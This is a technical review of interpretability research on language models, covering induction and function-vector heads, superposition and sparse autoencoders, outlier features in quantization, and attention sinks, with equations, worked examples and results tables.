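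Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They ranked the heads by induction score and by function-vector score, and took the top 2% from each ranking. In seven models the two groups shared no heads, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But most heads in each group also scored higher than about 90% of all heads on the other measure.

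This correlation can confound ablations. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the test but spared any head in the top 2% by function-vector score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop when they spared the top induction heads.

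The result was different for the token-loss difference that Olsson and colleagues used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Much of the apparent disagreement with the earlier work therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean two different abilities.

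Yin and Steinhardt also looked at Pythia's checkpoints, where induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores, but no induction head had started out as a function-vector head. Few-shot accuracy began to improve about when induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that learning to copy might help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, and that researchers could test this by suppressing induction heads during training.

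### Training a model that has little reason to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models with Pythia's settings on 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they left out the loss on every token an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. That model still received those tokens as input but was not trained to predict them.

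After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time and the modified one only 13.3%. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so the drop was caused by which tokens were ignored, not how many. The modified model also had no phase change.

The team then tested both fully trained models on 34 few-shot tasks that call for new answers, such as translation and naming capitals:

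| Test | Ordinary model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Prompts whose examples never contain the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second test is fairer, because some tasks have few possible answers and a model can sometimes answer correctly by copying one from the examples. Both models began to learn these tasks at about the same time, and function-vector heads developed in the modified model too. The phase change is therefore not necessary for this kind of few-shot learning. But the modified model still had some weak induction heads, so the experiment cannot rule out that a little copying helps. The main comparison also used only one run per model.

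When Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the token-loss difference using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed came mostly from the model learning to repeat earlier text.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention by encouraging copying. They mixed short repeated sequences of random tokens into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. The models developed stronger induction activity but did not consistently get better at few-shot tasks. On simple tasks such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best.

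### What survives of the original claim

The account of small attention-only models has held up well. Two heads in successive layers produce the copying, and they provide most of what these models gain from context. In large models, heads with the same behaviour form early in training and help to predict later text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) supports this last point in three further models, two of which have less common designs. Removing induction heads again harmed the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, while few-shot accuracy suffered more from the removal of function-vector heads.

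The claim that induction heads provide most in-context learning in large models does not hold for few-shot learning, the ability that made GPT-3 famous. Induction heads may still contribute to it. Sabry and Belz found that removing the top induction heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads. But they chose the heads by their copying scores, so some could also have been function-vector heads.

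Better ablations on the smallest models would not have revealed the problem, because removing either kind of head from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model has a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. The difference becomes clear only in larger models.

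## Superposition: from neurons with several meanings to a five-feature model and back

Researchers found induction heads in two-layer models that had no feed-forward layers, so they could not use those models to learn what feed-forward neurons do. Many neurons are hard to explain because they are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The neuron is in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier with several million parameters. The researchers used software to adjust an image until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting image contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that cats and cars have in common.

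Language models also have neurons with several meanings. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters). According to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them. Neurons with several meanings make circuits difficult to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them could stand for any of 25 relationships between those meanings.

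Olah and colleagues suggested that networks spread each feature across many neurons to fit in more features. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", although researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. The activity of a layer with 100 neurons is a vector with 100 entries, and each feature corresponds to a direction in this 100-dimensional space. Only 100 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but far more can be *nearly* at right angles, and the number that can be grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

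*Superposition* means storing more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, because the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others. If most features are rare, few are present at once and the interference stays small.

### A model with invented features

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, invented some. Their toy task is to compress a list of *n* numbers into a shorter list of *m* numbers and then reconstruct the original. Each number *x<sub>i</sub>* represents the strength of one feature. It is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network calculates:

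$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)=\text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx+b)$$

The matrix *W* has one column *W<sub>i</sub>* for each feature, which is that feature's direction in the compressed space. The network uses the same directions to read the features back out, then adds a learned bias *b*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error, with a weight *I<sub>i</sub>* for the importance of each feature:

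$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

If features are common, the network does best by keeping the *m* most important ones at right angles and dropping the rest. A network without the ReLU always does this. With the ReLU, the network stores more features as they become rarer. In a model with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began to share dimensions first, and eventually all of them overlapped.

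The loss when only one feature is present shows why the ReLU matters. If feature *i* has the value 1, the loss, added up over all choices of *i*, is:

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from representing features poorly, and the second is the loss from interference. If two directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative and the ReLU removes the interference. Features can therefore share a dimension without increasing the loss, as long as they do not appear together.

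### Two features in one dimension

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out a simple case in which two equally important features share one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. A network that stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second has an expected loss of *p*.

Alternatively, the network can store the features in opposite directions, with *W* = (1, −1). The compressed number is then *h* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the outputs are ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*):

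| Features | *h* | Output | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1 − *p*)² |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | *p*² |

The network fails only when both features are present, so its expected loss is 2*p*². If each feature is present 10% of the time, storing both gives an expected loss of 0.02 and dropping one gives 0.1. At 60%, the losses are 0.72 and 0.6. They are equal at 50%. A network that drops a feature can reduce its loss to *p*(1 − *p*) by always outputting that feature's average, which moves the break-even point to one third.

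Whether sharing is better also depends on the features' importance. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, dropping it gives a loss of 0.1*p* and storing both gives a loss of 1.1*p*², so sharing is better only if each feature is present less than about 9% of the time.

Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension at many combinations of sparsity and importance. The models switched abruptly between dropping a feature, sharing the dimension, and dedicating it to one feature, much as predicted from the calculated losses. But *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports a smooth change to polysemantic neurons in a different toy model.

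*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a simplified version with a quadratic loss. In that version, sharing can be best only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis here is the average of the feature's fourth power divided by the square of its average square. A feature that is +1 or −1 with a combined probability of *p*, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/*p*, so sharing can be best only if the feature is present less than a third of the time.

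Researchers often look for a feature by fitting a linear classifier, or probe, to a network's hidden state. The two-feature case also shows that a probe can do poorly even when the feature is present. The best linear readout from *h* explains only half the variation in either feature, however rare the features are, while the readout with a ReLU becomes almost perfect as they get rarer.

### Five features in two dimensions

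Elhage and colleagues also trained a model with five features of different importance and two dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. At a sparsity of 80%, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in directions spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. If the directions have length 1 and only the first feature is present, at full strength, the five outputs before the ReLU are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. The ReLU removes the negative numbers but leaves 0.309 for each neighbour. Increasing the squared length of each direction to 1.447 and adding a bias of −0.447 would remove these errors and keep the first output at 1. But a feature at half strength would then come out as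 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained models used only a slight negative bias, which reduces the false signals without weakening the real ones as much.

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, the team defined its dimensionality:

$$D_i=\frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here *Ŵ<sub>i</sub>* is *W<sub>i</sub>* rescaled to length 1. For the regular pentagon, *D* is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²), or 2/5, so the five features together use exactly two dimensions. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values of *D* clustered around those for regular shapes: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The researchers suspected that this pattern was at least partly specific to their toy model.

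These models have no neurons in the usual sense, because rotating all the directions together would not change the output. The team therefore added a ReLU to the compressed layer of a model with 10 features and five neurons. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron represented one feature. When features were present 5 to 8% of the time, the model stored eight features and all five neurons were polysemantic. Rare features and a shortage of neurons are therefore enough to produce polysemantic neurons, although those in large models may have other causes.

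### Recovering features from a language model

Researchers can read each feature's direction from the toy model's weights, but in a language model they know neither the directions nor how many there are. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the directions from a one-layer, 512-neuron transformer they had trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

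The team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that reconstructs the first network's activity from a small number of learned features. For an activity vector *x*, it calculates how strongly each feature is present and adds up the corresponding directions:

$$f_i=\text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i,\qquad \hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

*W<sub>e</sub>* and the two biases are learned, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*, with length 1. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

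$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The penalty makes the autoencoder tend to represent activity with few features. Suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activity is (1.2, 1.6). The first two can reproduce it with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, for a total of 2.8. The third can reproduce it alone with a strength of 2, so the penalty is smaller.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activity vectors, and concentrated on one with 4,096. Its features were generally easier to interpret than the neurons, and several had a specific meaning and a matching effect on the model's output that no single neuron had. The effects on the output are useful evidence because the training objective does not include them.

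But the experimenters chose the number of features, so that number is not evidence of superposition. They also found no single satisfactory measure of success, and they left open whether the model actually uses these features or the features are only a convenient description.

In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose parameter count it has not published. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) cites this work among methods that have extracted millions of feature directions from language models. Researchers have since used such features to study emergent misalignment, the subject of a later section.

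### Whether the recovered features belong to the network

A feature can look convincing even if the autoencoder has learned very little. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Korznikov and colleagues restricted autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, such as how well a description in words predicts when a feature is active. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

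*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, all at right angles to one another. When an autoencoder was allowed too few features at once, it mixed features that tended to occur together, even though the data had no superposition. The same happened when the features overlapped slightly. In a language model, where nobody knows how many features to allow, a mixed feature might still seem meaningful.

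Practical tests have also been disappointing. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that, on unfamiliar prompts, classifiers built on autoencoder features detected harmful requests less reliably than simple linear classifiers trained directly on the model's activity. The team then gave the method lower priority.

Even when researchers can read a feature accurately, the network may not use it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that in certain one-layer networks with random weights, a linear readout can tell whether any two features are both present. These networks are untrained, so they cannot have learned to use that information. Some autoencoder features change a model's output when researchers intervene on them, so autoencoders can separate useful directions from a large model's activity. But researchers have not shown that autoencoders recover the full set of features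 the model uses.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of dimensions

Neurons can also become polysemantic when a network has enough of them to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere. They are only at an angle to the neurons, and a rotation would line each one up with a single neuron.

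Chance can produce this kind of mixing. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. Training with noise or a preference for sparse activity can then preserve the arrangement. The Alignment Forum post similarly reports that small networks learned polysemantic solutions even when they were wide enough to solve a task perfectly with one feature per neuron.

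The loss used for language models can also favour polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one neuron that is either on or off. The text contains one of four equally likely features, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the network can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Neurons are scarce here, but the network treats two features as one instead of storing them in overlapping directions. The team had tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

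The post's author replies that no one has concretely demonstrated any of these alternatives in a real model, and that superposition probably causes a substantial share of polysemantic neurons. Activation functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. This puts some pressure on a network with spare neurons to represent different features in different neurons. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features.

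Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The observation that started this research, that some neurons have several meanings, is therefore poor evidence for superposition on its own. Better evidence would come from counting the features recoverable from a layer, or from effects that depend on how much the features overlap.

### Interference, scaling laws and adversarial examples

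Wider models should have less interference, because the average squared overlap between random directions in *m* dimensions is 1/*m*. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses this to explain why loss falls regularly as models grow. In toy models with 1,000 features, the researchers adjusted superposition by changing weight decay. With strong superposition, loss was proportional to 1/*m*, so doubling the width halved it.

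They then compared this prediction with openly released language models. The part of the loss that depends on width fell in proportion to 1/*m* raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width reduces it by 47%, close to the predicted 50%.

The comparison treats each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examines only the output matrix, which has one vector per token. These vectors must overlap because most models have tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer entries in each vector. Shi and colleagues note that the analysis did not measure the layers between input and output, where the more interesting features would be. The exponent also depends on how common the features are. If their frequencies fall steeply enough from the most common to the rarest, the toy model follows a different law. A match in one exponent therefore supports the explanation without ruling out others. A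 stronger test would change how often features appear in the training data and check whether the loss changes as the theory predicts.

Guo and colleagues found that even the toy model follows the 1/*m* rule only above a certain width. They used 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 present at a time. Narrow models dropped some features completely, although all the features were alike, and the loss fell slowly as width increased. Wider models represented every feature, and only then did the loss fall in proportion to 1/*m*. The width at which this changes grows roughly as:

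$$m^*\sim \bar E\,\ln\frac{n}{\bar E}$$

*Ē* is the average number of features present at once, and *n* is the total number of features. If *Ē* is 50 and *n* is 10,000, the formula gives 265, which is then multiplied by a constant that depends on how much feature strengths vary. The width therefore depends much more on the number of features present at once than on the total. Models narrower than this still stored more features than they had dimensions, so superposition alone does not produce the scaling law.

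Interference may also help explain adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to make mistakes. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with one target feature, and the small contributions add up. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gave a small classifier as many dimensions as classes. The class directions became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that interference helps cause this vulnerability in small models. For deeper image classifiers, the paper found only a correlation between attacks and interference, and it was stronger when the final layer was made narrower.

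### Correlated features and the toy geometry

The regular shapes in the toy model depend on its features being independent, but real features often occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their model tended to place features that occurred together at right angles, or side by side if there was not enough room, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between correlated features can be helpful. Suppose two features usually appear together and their directions have a dot product of 0.3. When both are present, each adds 0.3 to the other's readout, which strengthens a correct signal. Word patterns in real text are correlated enough for this to matter. Models trained with weight decay can benefit from this overlap, and they arrange features in clusters and circles similar to those in language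 models instead of spreading them as far apart as possible.

Correlations also determine whether models trained the same way arrange their features similarly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* compared 10 small models for each type of data, with each model representing 30 features in 10 dimensions. The researchers measured how similar the overlaps between the same pairs of features were across models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The average was 0.17 for uncorrelated features and 0.88 when correlations linked all the features. When features are uncorrelated, two small models trained the same way mostly place different features near each other, so we shouldn't expect a large model to match either of them in detail.

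The toy model may also exaggerate the importance of careful spacing. Its loss penalizes any positive interference, however slight, while the Alignment Forum post argues that small amounts probably make little difference in real networks. Some features in language models also don't fit the assumption of one direction each. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which some quantities vary along curved surfaces and some concepts occupy several dimensions. Researchers have found evidence of overlapping features in large models and can separate some of them, but the pentagons and tetrahedra have been shown only in the toy model.

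## Attention sinks and outlier features: finding their causes by retraining small models

In the simplest toy models of superposition, no single entry of the vector is special, but in trained language models a few channels of the hidden state have values many times larger than the rest on most tokens. Researchers call these channels *outlier features*. Many attention heads also give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it means, which makes that token an *attention sink*. Engineers came across both effects while trying to run large models more efficiently.

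### Outlier features and the jump at 6.7 billion parameters

Storing a model's numbers as 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers, a form of quantization, halves the memory they need. The simplest method divides 127 by the largest absolute value in a group of numbers, multiplies each number by the result, and rounds to the nearest integer. For 0.2, −0.5, 1.0 and 0.4, the multiplier is 127 and the integers are 25, −64, 127 and 51. Converting these back recovers the originals to within 2%. If the group also contains a 60, the multiplier falls to 2.1 and the same four numbers become 0, −1, 2 and 1. Converting these back gives 0, −0.47, 0.94 and 0.47, so the 0.2 is lost and the −0.5 and 0.4 now differ only in sign.

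In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) looked for such values in language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a channel as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of tokens. The share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the share of tokens with outliers jumped from 35% to 75%. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a passage of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six channels.

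The models depended heavily on these channels. Setting them to zero raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 600 to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for randomly chosen channels. The simplest 8-bit method increased the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, making it worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Dettmers and colleagues brought it back to 12.45 by keeping the outlier channels in 16 bits and using finer scaling for the rest.

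The same paper gives reasons to doubt that the jump was an effect of size. When the team plotted outliers against perplexity instead of parameter count, the outliers spread smoothly as models improved. The definition of an outlier also relies on cut-offs, which can make a gradual change look sudden. The team had chosen these cut-offs so that just one channel qualified in the smallest model. The simplest 8-bit method also did the most damage to the smallest model, raising its perplexity from 25.65 to 87.76.

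### Models of the same size with different training

Results from two released models of nearly the same size were a further reason to doubt that size was the cause. OPT-175B lost much of its ability when converted to 8 bits, while BLOOM-176B lost little. But the models differ in architecture and data, so comparing them could not isolate the cause. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) therefore trained models with the same architecture under different settings.

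They started with 410 million parameters, but 8-bit conversion did so little damage at that size that they could not compare settings. They moved up to 6 billion parameters and trained for up to 75,000 steps, or about 39 billion tokens. Increasing weight decay from 0.001 to 0.1 cut the accuracy lost in conversion from 1.36% to 0.09%. Limiting the size of gradients also helped, while dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, increased the accuracy loss. Training in bfloat16 led to less damage than training in fp16, a 16-bit format with a narrower range. This fits the two released models, since OPT-175B used fp16 and BLOOM-176B used bfloat16.

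The team then trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the best settings, and it lost only about a quarter of a percent in conversion. On three of the tests it lost 0.01%, compared with about 42% for OPT's 66-billion-parameter model, so size alone does not cause the failure. The evidence about outlier features is less direct, because no channel in the team's retrained models met the cut-off of 6. Looser definitions of an outlier feature did not clearly match the losses from conversion either.

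The amount of training also matters. Ahmadian and colleagues found that conversion did more damage as training went on. *S2D* (2026) compares three image models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, which share an architecture and size but had progressively more training. Outliers became more severe with each model, though their training also differed in other ways.

### Tracing outliers to the learning rule

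*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) replaced the cut-offs with a continuous measure, kurtosis. This is the ratio defined earlier for the values of a single feature, but here it is calculated from the typical sizes of all the channels in a layer. It is 1 when all channels are the same size, and approaches the number of channels when one is far larger than the rest. For four channels of sizes 1, 1, 1 and 10, it is 3.77, close to the maximum of 4.

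Earlier researchers had blamed the learned factors in the normalization steps for the outliers. He and colleagues trained 130-million-parameter models without these factors, and the outliers appeared anyway. That version had the highest kurtosis of all those they compared. Removing the normalization steps altogether reduced the outliers, but the team had to keep training stable by other means, such as applying QK-norm and scaling down each layer's contribution. They tested this redesign at 7 billion parameters with 6 billion tokens of training. The standard transformer's kurtosis exceeded 600, while the redesigned one's stayed below 10 with about the same loss.

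The other main factor is Adam, the learning rule behind AdamW. Adam favours particular channels because it scales the update to each weight by that weight's own gradient history. Most of a transformer's calculations do not favour particular channels, since the matrices that read the hidden state could adapt to any rotation of it. If Adam's scaling creates the outliers, running Adam in rotated coordinates should reduce them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tried random rotations in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). He and colleagues later used SOAP, a learning rule that runs Adam in coordinates chosen from the gradients, and report that its effect was similar to that of the random rotations.

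The following results are for models with 125 million parameters, trained on about 12 billion tokens at the same learning rate:

| Architecture | Learning rule | Kurtosis | Perplexity before conversion | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| No normalization steps | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| No normalization steps | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

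The standard model trained with AdamW is more than fifty times smaller than the size at which outliers had seemed to emerge, yet conversion nearly quadrupled its perplexity. Changing either the learning rule or the architecture prevented most of the damage, and neither change made the unconverted model worse.

Lowering the learning rate also reduced outliers, and so did increasing the small constant in Adam's denominator, which makes the updates depend less on each weight's history. At 7 billion parameters, however, increasing the constant slowed learning considerably. Wortsman and colleagues had improved their largest model by reducing the same constant, so the best setting for quantization may be a poor one for training.

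Kurtosis predicts the damage imperfectly. In the standard 125-million-parameter model, increasing the constant lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6, but 8-bit perplexity rose from 59 to 216, with wide variation between conversions. The two retraining studies also differ on dropout. Ahmadian and colleagues found that more dropout increased the damage, whereas He and colleagues found that removing it raised kurtosis in all three architectures they tested. The studies used models of very different sizes, so a setting's effect in one may not carry over to the other.

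He and colleagues also showed that when the vectors for different tokens point in nearly the same direction, either kurtosis, which measures outliers, or the correlation between channels has to be high. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer whose kurtosis passed 1,000 also had the most similar tokens, with an average similarity above 0.8. Kurtosis and similarity rose and fell together during training, but the mathematics does not establish which one causes the other.

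### First tokens that absorb attention

A chatbot stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. This store grows with the conversation. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that saving memory by keeping only the most recent tokens breaks models as soon as the first tokens drop out. On a long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

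Perplexity was still only 5.60 when the team replaced the four tokens with line breaks, so the tokens did not need to be meaningful. Xiao and colleagues proposed that heads place surplus attention on the first tokens, because attention weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and only the first tokens are visible from almost every position in the sequence.

They tested this by training 160-million-parameter models from scratch. An ordinary model needed at least two of its first tokens to work well on long text. A model trained with the same learned token at the start of every example needed only that token. Giving a model a dedicated sink therefore removes its dependence on the text's first tokens.

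### Sinks in models of 60 million parameters

Xiao and colleagues identified sinks mainly from pictures of attention patterns. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) defined a measure that works for any model. If *A*<sub>*i*,1</sub> is the attention that token *i* gives to the first of *T* tokens, a head's score is:

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{i,1}$$

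A head counts as having a sink if its score exceeds 0.3, and the measure for the whole model is the percentage of heads with a sink. In the 64-token passages that Gu and colleagues used, a head that spread its attention evenly over the available tokens would score 0.07, about a quarter of the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it was strict without being too sensitive to passage length, but acknowledge that they had no principled way to find the best value.

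By this measure, 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink. But sinks also occur in models as small as Pythia-14M. Of the model families examined, only Pythia showed a clear tendency for larger models to have more sinks.

Sinks also appeared when the input was a string of random tokens. Repeating one token 64 times removed the sinks in LLaMA and Mistral models but not in GPT-2. LLaMA and Mistral encode position only as the distance between tokens, so identical tokens have identical hidden states and none can draw more attention than the others. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position. Swapping the vectors for the first and fifth positions moved the sink to the fifth token.

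To find out when sinks form, Gu and colleagues trained models with the LLaMA design and about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They used 5 billion tokens of the Pile and 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each, so the models saw each token about four times. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and by the end 18.18% of heads had one. The team then varied one training choice at a time, starting with weight decay:

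| Weight decay | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| 0.001 | 15.39% | 3.72 |
| 0.01 | 15.23% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| 1 | 37.71% | 3.90 |
| 2 | 6.13% | 4.23 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

Attention sinks form even without weight decay, but moderately high weight decay more than doubles their number. At the highest values, the model learns poorly and the sinks disappear. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.1 made models easier to quantize. Sinks and quantization damage may often occur in the same models, but changing a training setting can increase one and reduce the other.

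Learning rate had a large effect too. Reducing it to a quarter of the default and training four times as long gave a lower loss, 3.67, but only 6.29% of heads had a sink. Sinks are therefore not simply a sign of a better model.

In models trained for the same number of steps on only 50 or 100 million tokens, fewer than 1% of heads developed a sink. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data rather than to overfitting. Their evidence is not decisive, because these models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when sinks normally appear.

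### Moving a sink and removing it

The position of the sink depends on the data and the loss function. Putting random tokens in the first two positions of every training example moved the sink to the second token, and putting the same token in the third position of every example moved it to the third. When the model received the first five tokens as a block and was trained to predict only what followed, the sink appeared on one of those five, but not always the first. When each token could attend to only a limited number of earlier ones, the sink stayed on the first token of the whole text, but no sink formed if that number was too small.

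Another experiment indicated that heads need somewhere to put attention without affecting the output. Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the output. The extra key became the sink in 73% of heads, no head used the first token as a sink, and loss barely changed. When they instead fixed the extra value at a large vector, most of the attention went back to the first token.

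If that need comes from the rule that weights sum to one, removing the rule should remove the sinks. The sigmoid function turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1, independently of the other scores. If three tokens each score −4, each gets a weight of 0.33 under softmax but only 0.018 under sigmoid, so the head can ignore all of them. With sigmoid attention, 0.44% of heads had a sink and the loss was 3.70, slightly better than with softmax. When the team divided the sigmoid weights by their total, so that they summed to one again, 30.24% of heads had a sink. Both versions use the sigmoid function, which suggests that the sinks arise because the weights must sum to one.

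Sigmoid attention had the same effect at 1 billion parameters, reducing sinks from 45.11% of heads to 2.46% while raising the loss from 3.07 to 3.10. Because sigmoid weights do not sum to one, Gu and colleagues rescaled them before applying the threshold. The measure therefore captures how each head divides its attention but not the total amount.

### A toy task that produces sinks

These experiments show which choices create sinks but not how training produces them. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) designed a toy task, Bigram-Backcopy, that is simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each sequence begins with a start token, followed by characters drawn from a vocabulary of 64. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare's text. But after any of three *trigger* characters ("t", "e" and the space),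 the sequence repeats the character before the trigger, so "he" is followed by another "h".

The team trained a transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward layer on about 1.3 billion tokens of this data. The feed-forward layer learned the character probabilities, and the head did the copying. Removing the head ruined the copying but did not affect the other predictions.

At a trigger, the head attended to the previous character. Everywhere else, it attended to the start token. This attention sink switched the head off, because the start token's value vector was so small that the head contributed almost nothing. Guo and colleagues call the head *active* in the first case and *dormant* in the second.

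Training produces this arrangement through a feedback loop. When the feed-forward layer already predicts the next character correctly, anything the head adds makes the prediction worse. The head does the least harm by attending to the token with the smallest value vector, so attention shifts to the start token. As the start token receives more attention, any misleading information in its value vector does more harm, so training shrinks that vector further. The smaller vector then attracts even more attention.

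The mathematical version uses a simplified network that has already learned the probabilities. If the start token's attention logit is *α* and the *M* other tokens have logits of zero, the start token's weight is:

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}$$

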